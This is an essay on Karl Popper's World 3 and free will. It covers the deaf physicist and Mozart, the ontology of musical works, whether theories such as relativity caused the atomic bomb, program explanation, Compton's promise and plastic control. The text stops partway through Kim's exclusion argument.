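In "Of Clouds and Clocks" Popper used music to argue against physical determinism, the doctrine that the physical state of the world at one time fixes everything that happens later. He imagined a physicist who is completely deaf and has never heard any music. If determinism were true, this physicist could write out all the symphonies of Mozart and Beethoven just by studying the composers' bodies in enough detail and predicting where they would put black marks on lined paper. He could even write the works they would have composed if they had eaten lamb instead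 of chicken. He wouldn't need to know any musical theory. Popper found this absurd and concluded that determinism was false.

In *The Open Universe*, Popper said that nobody could have predicted Mozart's G minor symphony in every detail from the state of Mozart's brain and surroundings, and that the opposite view was intuitively absurd. In Scientific American's *The Paradox of Karl Popper*, he called it "a ridiculous hypothesis" that we could use chemistry and physics to predict what Mozart would write tomorrow. A determinist will want a reason for rejecting that hypothesis, and Székely (2016), in *Indeterminizmus, kvantummechanika és akaratszabadság Karl Popper „nyitott világegyetem”-ében*, quotes László E. Szabó's complaint that Popper treats the question as settled because of what he already believes about free will.

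The physicist's task may be impossible even if determinism is true. According to *The Open Universe*, a review of Popper's book in the London Review of Books, no calculator smaller than the universe could hold the information needed to predict the future completely. The G minor symphony could then have been inevitable even though nobody could have worked it out beforehand. Popper partly answers this objection by defining "scientific" determinism as the claim that scientists could calculate future events as precisely as they liked, and his story is effective against that claim. But Székely points out that even Newton's physics is not deterministic by this definition because some of its equations are too hard to solve, although its basic laws are deterministic.

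The story is more convincing as an argument about explanation. If the deaf physicist succeeded, he would have every note of the Fifth but wouldn't know why any of them was there, or even that they were notes. Popper thought that explaining a piece of music requires mentioning other music. Frederick (2010), in *Popper and Free Will*, quotes him as saying that the most important part of the explanation is music's "internal laws and restrictions", which a composer absorbs and occasionally defies.

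Beethoven's sketches for the Fifth include 29 bars that he copied from the finale of Mozart's G minor symphony. The theme that opens Beethoven's third movement rises through the same intervals as Mozart's theme, in a different key and rhythm. A historian who knows this understands something about the third movement that the physicist does not. A milder physicalist can agree, since he holds only that the physical facts determine the other facts, not that they are the best way to explain them.

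### Types and indicated structures

Most philosophers who have written about musical works since the 1960s have agreed with Popper that the Fifth is not any particular physical object. Richard Wollheim, in *Art and Its Objects* (1968), treated it as a type and its performances as tokens, like the letter *a* and its occurrences on a page. He noticed that types share many properties with their tokens. For example, the Union Jack is rectangular, and so is each individual flag. This explains how the Fifth itself can begin with three short notes and a long one, even though we can hear it only through its tokens. Wollheim added that we typically speak of types when a group of particular things originates in a human invention.

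Wollheim's account needs no separate world to cover what Popper wanted to say about one symphony and its many embodiments. It is less clear about when the symphony began to exist. If a type is just a pattern of sounds that performers *could* produce, the pattern of the Fifth existed before Beethoven was born. Julian Dodd accepts this in *Works of Music* (2007) and says that composers discover their works, which may take as much creativity as discovering a proof. Popper could not have agreed, because he insisted that World 3 has a history and that people made it.

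Jerrold Levinson defended the belief that composers create their works. In "What a Musical Work Is" (1980) he argued that a work cannot be just a pattern of sounds, since two works with the same pattern might differ in important ways. Mendelssohn's overture to *A Midsummer Night's Dream* was original in 1826, but a composer who independently wrote the same notes in 1900 would have produced an unoriginal piece. Levinson therefore defined a work as a pattern of sounds and instruments *as indicated by a particular composer at a particular time*. To indicate a pattern is to select it and lay it down as the one to play. Even if the pattern is timeless, the work begins to exist only when its composer indicates that pattern.

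Dodd's and Levinson's accounts differ on the deaf physicist who writes out the symphony that Beethoven would have composed after eating lamb. Dodd can say that the physicist has discovered a work, even if only by accident. On Levinson's account, the physicist has probably not composed anything, because he has predicted some marks without choosing any sounds.

Levinson's account is closer to what Popper wanted. The work is abstract, people made it at a particular time, and its character depends on the musical problems and traditions of that time. The account also assumes less than World 3, since Levinson does not have to claim that the work acts on anybody. But one may doubt that choosing a pattern brings a new abstract object into existence. If I pick the number 7 on a Tuesday, I don't seem to create a further thing, 7-as-picked-on-Tuesday. A simpler version would say that there is a timeless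 pattern and that Beethoven was the first to choose it. This is like the answer that worked for chess, where people made the rules at a particular time but what follows from them is timeless. Popper would have to give up the claim that the symphony is a single thing that is both abstract and made, but he could keep nearly everything else he said about it.

Levinson counts the instruments as part of the work, which also raises a problem for Popper's idea that a work's content is what a translator preserves. Franz Liszt arranged the Fifth for piano. Anyone who knows the symphony recognises it at once in the arrangement, yet for Levinson the arrangement is a different work. Popper's translation test suits theories well and poems less well, but it is hard to say what the test would mean for music.

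### Culture and the American Constitution

Near the end of the Michigan lecture, Popper remarks that World 3 is very nearly what anthropologists call culture, and that "cultural evolution" means much the same as the evolution of World 3. The main difference is that anthropologists tend not to separate a thing from its embodiments. They count both a pot and its design as culture, whereas Popper assigns the clay to World 1.

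Popper's political example is the American Constitution. When historians discuss its influence on other countries, they do not mean the influence of the four sheets of parchment in Washington. The Constitution also had consequences that its framers had not planned. They gave each member of the Electoral College two votes for president and made the runner-up vice-president. Once organised parties formed, electors who voted for both of their party's candidates were bound to produce a tie. This happened in 1800, when Thomas Jefferson and his running mate, Aaron Burr, received 73 votes each. The House of Representatives needed 36 ballots to choose Jefferson, and in 1804 an amendment separated the votes for president and vice-president.

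Ian Jarvie, a philosopher of social science who had studied with Popper, applied World 3 to society as a whole in *Concepts and Society* (1972). He placed the social world between the hard physical world and the soft world of the mind. People navigate it with mental maps of where they stand, where they want to go and what dangers lie on the way. Unlike maps of mountains, these maps help to create what they describe. A bank, for example, is sound partly because its customers think it is. Yet each person encounters other people's maps as something hard, and learns by trial and error where they lead. Jarvie meant to extend Popper's idea, unlike Bloor, who replaced World 3 with society.

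The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas discussed Jarvie's proposal in *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981). He objected that Popper had mainly scientific theories in mind and neglected the parts of culture that are not knowledge, such as values and moral norms. As a result, he argued, the people Jarvie describes behave too much like social scientists, constantly testing hypotheses about their surroundings. Habermas thought that in everyday life people take most of their culture for granted and examine part of it only when something goes wrong. He also said that Jarvie failed to distinguish merely inherited values from norms that an institution has made binding.

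Habermas proposed three worlds of his own: an objective world of facts, a social world of norms that people recognise as legitimate, and, for each person, a subjective world of experiences. Someone who tells a colleague to close the window assumes that the window is open, that he has the right to give the order, and that he sincerely wants it closed. The colleague can challenge any of these assumptions, and each challenge concerns a different world.

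The complaint about science is partly unfair, since Popper included myths, songs and symphonies in World 3. But he based the core of his case on logical relations such as contradiction, which hold between theories but not between symphonies.

Habermas's point about institutions is stronger. French voters approved a new constitution in 1793, but the government suspended it and it never came into force. Its content is as definite as that of the American Constitution, and scholars can compare the two, look for contradictions and work out unintended consequences. But no judges, officials or citizens act on the French one. Popper could say that this is a fact about Worlds 1 and 2. But then an institution such as the American Constitution belongs to all three worlds, and its place in World 3 accounts only for what it shares with the French constitution.

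## Relativity and the atomic bomb: can a theory be a cause?

In Michigan, Popper called his main argument for the reality of World 3 "very simple". He argued that scientific theories are real because people have used them to transform their surroundings, and whatever can have such effects is real. His example was the atomic bomb, which he traced to two papers Einstein published in 1905. In *Popper's World 3*, Feser (2010) also uses nuclear weapons to illustrate how World 3 acts on the physical world through people's minds.

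### A test for what is real

Popper wanted to avoid a quarrel about the word "real", since people can call whatever they like real. He began with physical objects that we can handle, which nobody doubts are real. He guessed that babies get their first idea of reality from such objects, especially the ones they can put in their mouths.

Physicalists accept as real even things that are too big or too small to handle, and things that last only an instant. They also accept magnetic attraction, fields and radiation, because these act on ordinary objects. X-rays, for example, leave marks on a photographic plate. Popper turned this practice into a test, by which something is real if it can act, directly or indirectly, on physical things, especially those we can easily handle. He thought that theories passed because they have changed the physical world far more than screwdrivers or scissors have.

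The test is fair to physicalists because it comes from them, but fields pass it more clearly than theories do. Physicists can say where a magnetic field is, how strong it is, and how hard it will pull on a given piece of iron. Nobody can say anything like this about a theory, so Popper's argument depends heavily on the word "indirectly".

The search for Vulcan shows how vague that word is. Nineteenth-century astronomers pointed their telescopes near the Sun to look for this planet, which does not exist. If Vulcan indirectly moved the telescopes, it passes the test. Popper would surely answer that the planet did nothing, and that Le Verrier's *theory* about it had the effect. But his opponents can reply in the same way that the theory did nothing either, and that the astronomers' thinking about it had the effect.

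### From two papers to a bomb

Einstein's special theory of relativity assumes that the laws of physics, including the speed of light, are the same for all observers in steady motion. He submitted his paper on it in June 1905. In September he followed it with a paper of three pages, which derived a further result roughly like this:

1. A body at rest sends out two equal flashes of light in opposite directions, with total energy *E*. The recoils cancel, so the body stays at rest.
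2. An observer moving past at speed *v* measures more energy in the flashes. According to special relativity, the total is *E*/√(1 − *v*²/*c*²), where *c* is the speed of light.
3. For this observer, the extra energy must come from the body's energy of motion. At low speeds it is very nearly ½(*E*/*c*²)*v*².
4. The energy of motion is ½*mv*². The body's speed has not changed, so its mass *m* must have fallen by *E*/*c*².

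This is the origin of *E* = *mc*². Popper thought it must have surprised Einstein, and Einstein's 1905 letter to his friend Conrad Habicht supports this. Einstein wrote that he could not tell whether God was laughing at the argument and leading him by the nose.

Because *c*² is so large, a tiny loss of mass corresponds to a vast amount of energy. The bomb that destroyed Nagasaki lost about one gram of mass. In the *Introduction* to the US government's official 1945 account of the bomb project, Henry Smyth wrote that most practical physicists and engineers had regarded the equivalence of mass and energy as a mathematical fiction of no practical importance. Einstein had suggested testing it on radioactive substances, but Smyth thought that even Einstein could hardly have foreseen the bomb.

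According to Popper, the French physicist Paul Langevin was apparently the first to see that the formula might explain the Sun's heat, and that it implied a huge release of energy from atomic nuclei. Historians more often credit the idea about the Sun to Jean Perrin and Arthur Eddington, who suggested around 1920 that stars shine by turning hydrogen into helium.

More importantly, relativity did not lead to the bomb in the way Popper implied. The formula *E* = *mc*² applies to every release of energy, including a chemical explosion. A tonne of TNT loses about a twentieth of a milligram of mass when it explodes. So nobody could learn from the formula that uranium would make a bomb.

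Physicists learned that from experiments. In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium, a much lighter element, in uranium that they had bombarded with neutrons. Lise Meitner and her nephew Otto Frisch realised that the uranium nucleus had split in two. They estimated that the electric repulsion between the halves would release about 200 million electronvolts, a huge amount for a single atom. Meitner then worked out that the two halves would weigh less than the original nucleus by about a fifth of a proton's mass, which by Einstein's formula comes to about the same energy. The formula helped to confirm their idea, but they could estimate the energy without it.

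Robert Serber gave the introductory lectures on the bomb at Los Alamos, where the Americans designed it. Looking back on them in *The Los Alamos Primer* (1992), he wrote that Einstein's theory "is not required in discussing fission" (reprinted on MathPages). The statistician Cosma Shalizi makes the same point in a review of the book, saying that the bomb's designers needed to know only that fission releases energy, and how much.

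Einstein's best-known contribution to the bomb was signing a letter that warned about fission bombs. Physics Today's *Revisiting The Los Alamos Primer* recounts that Leo Szilard and Edward Teller persuaded him to sign it, and that it reached President Roosevelt in October 1939. Relativity may have helped by making Einstein famous. But this is not the kind of influence Popper had in mind, because a theory can make its author famous among people who know nothing of its content.

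A better example for Popper would have been the memorandum that Frisch and Rudolf Peierls wrote in Birmingham in March 1940. Einstein's letter had suggested that a bomb might be too heavy to carry by air. Frisch and Peierls calculated that about 600 grams of uranium-235, a rare form of the metal, would be enough for a chain reaction. The true figure for a bare sphere is about 50 kilograms, but their memorandum convinced the British government that a bomb was worth investigating. Even a badly mistaken calculation can have enormous effects, which fits Popper's view that false theories belong to World 3 as much as true ones. Popper's historical error does little to weaken his argument, as long as theories of some kind helped to produce the bomb.

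### Einstein's thinking or Einstein's theory?

Popper stated his opponents' replies himself. The dualist says that the causes were the thoughts of particular people, such as Einstein and Langevin, helped by their brains and by printed papers, and that there is no need to add the theory itself. The physicalist leaves out conscious thoughts too and gives brains and papers a larger role. Serber's lectures, for example, became a 24-page document. On the physicalist's account, light from its pages entered the eyes of new arrivals, changed their brains, and so changed what they did with uranium and plutonium.

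Popper replied that scientists think *about* something. They criticise the content of a theory, improve it and work out what follows from it. Grasping this content, he said, gives a mind the power to change the physical world.

He supported this with a remark by the eighteenth-century politician Edmund Burke, who said he had never seen a plan that did not gain from the comments of people much less intelligent than its authors. Popper inferred that critics must be working on the plan itself rather than on its authors' thoughts, and compared them to mechanics improving an engine. Although it seems natural to say that several people are working on one plan, a dualist can say that each critic has his own version in mind and that they keep these versions consistent by talking.

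The comparison with an engine is also awkward for Popper. In *The Self and Its Brain*, he cites Einstein's remark that it is unscientific to imagine a thing that acts but cannot be acted upon, and uses it against the view that the body affects the mind but the mind never affects the body. Yet he also proposed that a theory's content is the set of everything that follows from it. A mechanic can change an engine's valves and still have the same engine, but if physicists change what follows from a theory, they have a different set, and so a different theory, while the old one remains unchanged. By Einstein's standard, then, a theory is a poor candidate for something that acts.

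Popper also compared a mathematician studying numbers to a painter whose sitter keeps still but affects the painter by being there. The sitter does this through the light that travels from his face to the painter's eyes, whereas nothing travels from the number 17 to a mathematician. In 1973 the American philosopher Paul Benacerraf raised a well-known problem about this. If we can only know about things that affect us, and numbers affect nothing, it is hard to see how anyone knows any arithmetic. Popper avoids the problem by saying that numbers do affect us, but he never explains how.

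In the same lecture, Popper even seems to agree with the dualist. He explains that when we say Michael Faraday influenced James Clerk Maxwell, we mean that Maxwell's thinking resulted partly from reading Faraday's papers and grasping their content. He says that causal relations of this kind hold between thought processes "and not between thought contents", which are related by logic.

These statements are consistent if a content can affect a thought but not another content. Faraday's theory could then affect Maxwell's thinking, though not Maxwell's theory directly. But the dualist will ask what the content adds to an explanation that already includes Faraday's papers and Maxwell's reading of them.

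### Consequences nobody had noticed

Popper answered that special relativity had consequences that Einstein did not think of in 1905. This is a good reason to distinguish a theory from anyone's thoughts about it, but a much weaker reason to think that the theory causes anything. In June 1905, *E* = *mc*² already followed from what Einstein had written, but as far as anyone knows it made no difference to him or anybody else until he derived it. Once he had, the dualist could again say that Einstein's thinking, rather than the theory, caused what followed.

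Popper gives a stronger example in *Materialism Criticized*. Part of Frege's work on the foundations of arithmetic was already in print when Russell wrote to him in 1902, pointing out a contradiction in it. Frege's axioms allowed a set of all the sets that are not members of themselves, and such a set would be a member of itself exactly when it was not. The contradiction had existed for years before anyone was aware of it, and during that time nobody's brain was in a state that would have led him to say that the theory was inconsistent. When Frege saw the contradiction, he was deeply shaken and wrote that arithmetic was "tottering". Popper concluded that the inconsistency itself was part of the cause of Frege's state of mind, and so of the marks he made on paper.

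Popper argued that if Frege's theory had been consistent, Frege could not have applied Russell's proof to it, and so would not have convinced himself that it was untenable. But a faulty proof can convince people, as Kempe's did for eleven years. We also can't test the effect of Frege's contradiction the way we test whether a switch causes a lamp to light, by flipping the switch and leaving everything else alone. The contradiction follows from his axioms, so the only way to remove it is to change the axioms, and then the ink on his pages would have been different too. The physicalist can therefore attribute any difference in Frege's reaction to the ink and its effect on his brain.

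Some unnoticed mathematical facts seem to make a difference before anyone grasps them. For over two thousand years, people tried and failed to construct a square with exactly the same area as a given circle, using only a ruler and compasses. In 1882 Ferdinand von Lindemann proved that the construction is impossible. His theorem explains why all the earlier attempts failed, though nobody who made them knew it at the time.

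This is a difficult example for Popper, because he held that World 3 affects the physical world only through minds that grasp it. Either the theorem affected the drawings directly or, as seems far more likely, it explains the failures without having caused them. Each failure had ordinary causes, such as a line drawn in the wrong place, and the theorem explains why no other line would have been right. If a mathematical fact can explain events without causing them, perhaps the content of a theory can too.

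### A cracked flask

The philosophers Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit developed an idea of this kind in "Program Explanation" (1990). They imagined a closed glass flask of water that cracks when the water boils. We say that the flask cracked because the water reached boiling point, but the temperature does not itself strike the glass. Particular fast-moving molecules hit one spot and broke the bonds there. If those molecules had missed, others would almost certainly have broken the glass instead. Jackson and Pettit said that the temperature *programs* for the crack, by analogy with a computer program, which ensures that something happens while the circuits physically bring it about.

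The temperature is therefore relevant to the crack without producing it. Someone who knew the path of every molecule, but not that the water was boiling, could explain how the flask cracked but would not know that it would have cracked even if the molecules had moved differently.

The memorandum from Birmingham seems to work similarly. If Frisch and Peierls had explained their calculation over the telephone, or in French to French speakers, different sounds or marks would have affected different nerve cells, but physicists who understood the calculation would still have concluded that a bomb might be possible. So it is informative to say that the government acted because of the memorandum's content, even if every step involved only ink, light and brains.

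Popper had come close to this view in 1977. In *Materialism Criticized*, his interactionist says that a computer's property of conforming to logical standards has physical effects and is therefore real. The property is abstract, since computers made of very different parts can have it. On Jackson and Pettit's account, Popper could say that this property helps explain the computer's behaviour, but not that it physically produces that behaviour.

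Some critics object that a property that produces no effects itself is not really relevant, and that Jackson and Pettit have only described how we talk. But even if their account succeeds, it doesn't give Popper all he wanted. The relevant property in the flask is a state of the water, and in the case of the bomb it is presumably a state of the physicists, who understood and accepted a certain calculation. The calculation itself, as an abstract object, is not a state of anybody.

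When we say that a flask cracked because the water in it reached 100 degrees, we use the number 100 to pick out a temperature, but nobody thinks that the number itself cracked the flask. In 1979 the philosopher Paul Churchland compared talk of beliefs with this kind of measurement. We may use a theory to pick out a state of someone's mind or brain, much as we use a number to pick out a temperature. The comparison also explains the role of logic. Because 100 is greater than 90, we can tell that heat will flow from water at 100 degrees to water at 90. Similarly, because one statement follows from another, we can often tell what a competent physicist will conclude next.

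On this view, I don't see how contents could pass Popper's test. But Popper could have changed the test to say that something is real if our best explanations cannot do without it. This is close to Quine and Putnam's argument for the existence of numbers. Both the number 100 and Frisch and Peierls's calculation might then count as real, although neither ever moved anything. This would establish less than Popper claimed, and physicalists who think that only causes are real would still not accept it.

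### Fictions and simplicity

The charge of *hypostatization*, or treating an abstraction as a thing, describes a real mistake. People make it if they hear that the average household contains 2.4 people and think this describes an actual household. The sentence is a short way of saying that the number of people divided by the number of households is 2.4. Popper's critics thought that talk about theories was similarly a short way of talking about papers, brains and speech.

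The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Popper refused to argue about the words "world" and "real", and was content to call World 3 objects abstract and their embodiments concrete. In Michigan he said that his thesis, that theories causally influence physical objects, did not depend on calling theories real. This answers any complaint about his vocabulary, but not the charge of hypostatization, because if theories are fictions, they can't influence anything.

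The consequences that nobody has thought of give Popper a good reply to the claim that theories are merely a manner of speaking, even though they were a poor argument that theories are causes. We can restate the sentence about the average household without mentioning an average household. It is much harder to restate "relativity has consequences that nobody will ever think of" as a sentence about papers, brains and speech, because none of these will ever contain those consequences. The physicalist could talk instead about sentences that somebody *could* derive. But he means derive correctly, so he has to say what makes a derivation correct when nobody ever carries it out.

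The physicalist's other complaint is that Popper's three worlds violate Ockham's razor, the principle that we should not assume more kinds of things than we need. In *Materialism Criticized* Popper admitted that physicalism would be intellectually satisfying if it fitted the facts. But he denied that appeals to simplicity could settle the matter, because they do not settle such questions even in physics. Descartes and Newton proposed simple theories of matter that turned out to be wrong, and physicists had recently found many particles that quantum theory had not led them to expect. He accused materialists of getting rid of interesting problems by persuading themselves that the world would be simpler without them. He saw the choice as one between unease and intellectual ease, which he also called "smugness".

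This is a reasonable warning, but the new particles are not a good precedent for World 3. Physicists accepted them because they left tracks in detectors and because theories that included them led to new tests. Popper made these remarks mainly to defend consciousness, which he compared to electrons, as something psychologists assume in order to explain what people report. He described experiments with optical illusions, in which people who know that two lines are equal still say they look unequal. He offered no similar experiment for World 3, and it is hard to think of one whose result would surprise a physicalist. World 3 is a philosophical proposal, and Popper thought people could criticise such proposals even when they could not test them. The case for it then depends on whether it explains things that simpler views cannot. That case is stronger for validity and unnoticed consequences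 than for the atomic bomb.

### Why there has to be a mind in between

Popper said that, to the best of his knowledge, World 3 always acts on World 1 through a mind. A printed formula will burn whether or not anyone can read it, but its content can affect World 1 only if someone reads it. He said that various physicists had to become interested in relativity, work out its consequences and grasp them before the theory could influence the construction of the bomb.

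Some people had suggested to Popper that computers could do this too, because they can work out a theory's consequences. He agreed that they can, "if we have constructed them" and given them programs that we have thought out. As with the machine that says "Mike", he credited the designer.

Somebody understood the program, but Popper's rule seems to require somebody to understand the particular theory or consequence that has the effect, and this need not happen. Suppose a computer calculates his fifty-figure tables of logarithms and sends them to an automatic lathe instead of a library. The lathe then cuts metal according to figures that nobody has looked at.

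Something similar happened to the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999. One program reported the force of the spacecraft's thrusters in pounds, while another treated the figures as newtons, which are less than a quarter as large. Engineers understood each program but did not notice the inconsistency until the spacecraft was lost. If contents have effects at all, this inconsistency had one before anyone grasped it. Popper could still say that there must be a mind *somewhere* in the history, since people wrote the programs. That rule is plausible but weaker than the one he stated.

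Popper then asked whether computers can think, and answered with an emphatic "No". He was more hesitant about whether people would ever build a machine that could, saying that after the moon landings one should not be dogmatic about what people can achieve. But he did not expect anyone to make a conscious machine without first making a living organism, which already seemed difficult. Consciousness has a biological function in animals, and he thought a machine was unlikely to be conscious unless it needed to be. A conscious machine would probably have to be an artificial animal that moved around, aimed to survive for a long time and required "a kind of pilot". He was impressed by the power of computers, but thought people made too much fuss about them.

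Popper pointed out that even we fall asleep when our consciousness has nothing to do. Yet sleepers dream, and he himself counted dreaming as a low level of consciousness, so consciousness doesn't seem to switch off whenever it isn't needed. His remarks also conflate being conscious with understanding a theory. The link between World 3 and World 1 requires understanding, and he did not show that only a conscious being can understand. In Amsterdam, he had defined World 2 more loosely, allowing that it might consist of dispositions to behave in certain ways rather than conscious states. If dispositions are enough, an unconscious machine that reliably acted on the consequences of a theory might belong to World 2. In Michigan, he defined World 2 by feelings, thoughts and experiences, which makes it much harder for such a machine to qualify.

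## A promised lecture: how plans can steer bodies

If theories and plans affect the physical world only through somebody's mind, that mind still has to move a body. In his lecture "Of Clouds and Clocks", Popper discussed an ordinary case, a man who keeps an appointment. He took the example from the American physicist Arthur Compton, who shared the 1927 Nobel Prize for showing that X-rays behave like particles when they bounce off electrons. Popper gave the lecture in Compton's memory at Washington University in St. Louis, where Compton had been chancellor. The Hoover Institution's *Popper (Sir Karl R.) papers, 1928-1995* date it to 21 April 1965.

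Compton had agreed by letter to lecture at Yale at five o'clock on 10 November. His work then took him to the Rocky Mountains and later to Italy. Yale announced the lecture, and people came to hear it. *Freedom And Plastic Control* (1972), a paper from Lakatos and Watkins's seminar at the London School of Economics, quotes his remark that a "phototropic organism", one that turns towards the light, would not easily leave sunny Italy for "chilly New Haven". He said that his arrival was fantastically improbable as a physical event. His audience were still right to expect him, because they knew what he meant to do.

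### Compton's problem and Descartes's problem

Popper drew two problems from this story. *Compton's problem*, as he called it, is how abstract things such as aims, rules and agreements can influence the movements of people, and perhaps of animals. *Descartes's problem* is how states of mind, such as a wish or a decision, can move a person's limbs. Someone might solve Descartes's problem by explaining how Compton's decision to sail moved his legs, and still not explain how his agreement with Yale influenced that decision.

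Compton exaggerated the improbability, because how likely an event is depends on what else we take into account. An Atlantic salmon hatches in a river, spends a year or more at sea, and finds its way back to the same river, partly by smell. Its return is also fantastically improbable if we think of the salmon only as a body that drifts and feeds, but it is not very surprising once we include its nervous system. Similarly, a physicist who knew the state of Compton's brain, including the traces the letter had left there, might have thought his arrival very likely.

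In practice, nobody could have made the physical prediction, whereas the secretary at Yale made the other one from a single letter. But, as with Mozart's G minor symphony, this does not count against determinism. In some deterministic systems, a tiny difference at the start leads to a large difference later. *Popper on Determinism* (1995) points out that Popper himself drew attention to this extreme sensitivity long before chaos theory was fashionable among philosophers.

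### Clouds and clocks

Popper imagined all physical systems arranged in a line. At one end he put clouds, which are disorderly and hard to predict, and at the other a good pendulum clock. The solar system belongs near the clock and a swarm of gnats near the clouds. Each gnat flies about erratically but turns back when it gets too far from the middle of the swarm. Popper also mentions a family on a picnic, who wander through the woods for hours without ever going far from their car.

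Newton's success persuaded many people that clouds are really clocks, and that the weather seems irregular only because we know too little about it. Peirce suggested instead that even the best clock is to some degree a cloud, because heat keeps the molecules in its parts moving at random. He suggested this decades before quantum theory gave physicists a strong reason to take chance seriously.

The idea of a physically *closed* system troubled Popper most about determinism. In such a system, atoms, forces and fields interact only with one another, according to definite laws that leave no room for outside interference. "It is this closure of the system that creates the deterministic nightmare," he wrote. He thought the problem of determinism was worth discussing seriously only in this form.

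Popper argued that in a deterministic world, reasons would have no effect on what people do or believe. The motion of particles would have taken Compton to New Haven whether or not his promise gave him a reason to go, and a deaf physicist could have written Beethoven's symphonies by studying the physical state of Beethoven's body. If somebody accepted determinism after hearing an argument for it, the argument would not be what convinced him.

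This is close to an argument of Haldane's that Popper later gave up in its simple form because of computers. For the same reason, an argument could still affect what people believe even if the physical world is closed.

### Why chance is no better

Hume had written that there is nothing between chance and "an absolute necessity". Moritz Schlick, the philosopher at the centre of the Vienna Circle, adopted this view. If they were right, Compton's arrival at Yale was either necessary or due to chance.

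Compton had modelled an undetermined decision as an amplifier connected to a bomb, though he did not much like the model. A single quantum jump, which nobody can predict, would either set off the bomb or destroy the relay needed to set it off, so a tiny random event could have consequences as large as those of an important decision. In a passage of the lecture that Information Philosopher reprints, Popper answered that one could instead toss a penny to decide whether to pull a trigger. He admitted that something similar may happen in the brain of a driver or pilot who has no time to think. But he did not find snap decisions very interesting, and he wanted to know how people act after deliberating.

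According to Frederick, Popper later saw that this objection was unfair because it assumes that the random event *is* the decision. Random events in the brain might only supply the options, and the person could then choose among them non-randomly.

His second objection matters more for his view of the physical world. Laws that give only probabilities still fix how often things happen in the long run. Suppose the laws give anyone in exactly Compton's physical state a 0.3 probability of boarding the ship. A mind could perhaps decide *which* times he boarded, but in 100 such cases he would have to board 30 times, give or take 10 or so. If people in that state who had made a promise boarded 99 times out of 100, the laws would be wrong. Popper concluded that a free agent must be able to interfere even with laws of chance.

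### The soap bubble

Popper called his answer *plastic control*. It is looser than a clock's rigid control of its hands. It guides something without determining every detail, and the thing it guides can act back on it.

Popper's example was a soap bubble. The air inside is a cloud of molecules that would drift away without the film. The film is also rather cloudlike, and without the air it would shrink into a drop. Each therefore controls the other.

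The physics is simple enough to write down. A film with surface tension γ and radius *r* raises the pressure inside by

Δ*p* = 4γ/*r*

For a typical soap bubble with a radius of 2 centimetres, that is about 5 pascals, or a twenty-thousandth of atmospheric pressure. If a draught squeezes the bubble, the pressure inside rises and pushes the film back out. If the bubble swells, the pressure falls and the film moves back in. A bubble therefore keeps its size fairly well, although no molecule in it has a fixed place.

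Popper thought living things consist of many such controls, arranged in levels, and that they work by the same trial and elimination of error that he saw in science and evolution. People can do much of this in their heads, by imagining the results of possible actions and rejecting the worst. Language also lets them criticise their aims and the standards by which they judge a plan.

Compton's promise fits this description well. It left open which ship he took, what he packed and when he left his hotel. If he had thought of staying another week in Italy, and worked out that the next ship would reach New York on 12 November, he would have rejected that plan because it did not meet a condition set by the promise. If he missed a train, he could take another, and the condition would stay the same. The promise therefore explains why he would have reached New Haven whichever of many routes he took,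 which a list of his actual movements does not explain.

Compton could also control the plan. He could have asked Yale for a different date, or decided that a family illness mattered more than a lecture. Popper said that we submit to our theories freely, after critical discussion of the alternatives. The same seems true of most promises, though Compton could not revise this one as freely as a theory, since Yale had a say in it.

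This is a sensible account of how a promise guides someone, and it helps solve Compton's problem. But it doesn't support the idea that anything non-physical is involved. The bubble is a good example of plastic control, and everything in it follows ordinary physics. If air and soap can control each other loosely in a closed physical world, the parts of a brain presumably can too, so Popper needed a separate argument that the physical world is open.

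### Two Comptons

Frederick thinks that plastic control also fails to explain freedom. Popper wanted freedom to combine something almost random with something like an aim or standard that selects. In Popper's view, Compton would not be free if the aim determined what he does. So we can imagine two Comptons in Italy, exactly alike in body, mind and history, who have read the same letter and weighed the same reasons, yet one sails and the other stays. Nothing about either man explains the difference, so it looks like luck.

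In 1934 the philosopher R. E. Hobart, whom Frederick quotes, made the same complaint by comparing an uncaused act of will to a man's legs suddenly carrying him somewhere he did not want to go. Bertrand Russell made a related point, that we try to influence other people because we think we know roughly what will cause them to act as we wish. The secretary at Yale would have had no reason to write to Compton if letters had no regular effect on what people do.

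Frederick answers Russell with Popper's own theory of propensities. A promise can make someone very likely to turn up without making it certain, and that is enough to book a hall. People can change their habits, but never all of them at once, so they remain fairly predictable.

Frederick answers Hobart by distinguishing between what is objectively a matter of chance and what is done *by* chance. Suppose his telephone has a fault and sometimes connects him to the wrong number. If he dials a friend and gets through, he has telephoned her intentionally, even though there was a chance he would fail. This is right, but the chance in this example comes after he has decided to call, whereas with the two Comptons it comes in the decision itself. Frederick replies that a decision is something a person does, not something that happens to him. That is true of both Comptons, but it doesn't explain why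 only one of them sailed.

### Opening World 1

Popper returned to the subject in "Indeterminism Is Not Enough", a 1973 essay that became an afterword to *The Open Universe* in 1982. Székely quotes its central complaint, that a God who plays dice does not make room for human freedom by doing so. We want to understand how we can act rationally and after deliberation, and learning that we can act unpredictably does little to explain that. Popper concluded that human freedom requires indeterminism, but that World 1 must also be open to influence from World 2 and, through it, from World 3.

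He had two main pieces of evidence, which Frederick sets out. One comes from the history of physics. Electric and magnetic forces, which nobody managed to reduce to Newton's mechanics, turned out to move bodies in ways that his laws did not predict. Physicists later found that nuclear forces could interfere with electrical processes. So they are used to learning that something outside a set of laws can disturb the processes those laws cover.

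These cases are a good reason to doubt that any present theory covers everything, but each discovery was of something physical. Physicists discovered electricity because they could measure movements of bodies that mechanics could not explain. If minds interfere with physical laws, we should expect something comparable in the brain, such as nerve cells that fire when, given their chemistry, they should not, but nobody has found this. The philosopher David Papineau has argued that closure became widely accepted only during the twentieth century, partly because physiologists had by then studied living cells in great detail without finding any special vital or mental forces. This evidence is far from complete, since nobody has followed every particle in a working brain, but it counts against Popper's view.

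His other evidence came from evolution. Pain seems to work as a warning, and thinking ahead helps animals and people avoid danger. Natural selection could hardly have favoured pain as a warning if pain never affected what animals do. This is a strong objection to *epiphenomenalism*, the view that the brain produces experiences but that experiences have no effects. The argument has little force against a physicalist who thinks pain is a brain process, since on that view pain can make an animal pull its paw away without any interference from outside physics.

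### The exclusion argument

The most influential argument from closure is the work of Jaegwon Kim (1934–2019), a Korean-American philosopher who refined it from the late 1980s onwards. Applied to Compton, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Compton's decision caused his legs to carry him up the gangway.
2. Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause (causal closure). So something physical, presumably a state of Compton's brain, was sufficient to move his legs.
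3. The decision was not the same thing as that brain state, or as any other physical cause of the movement.
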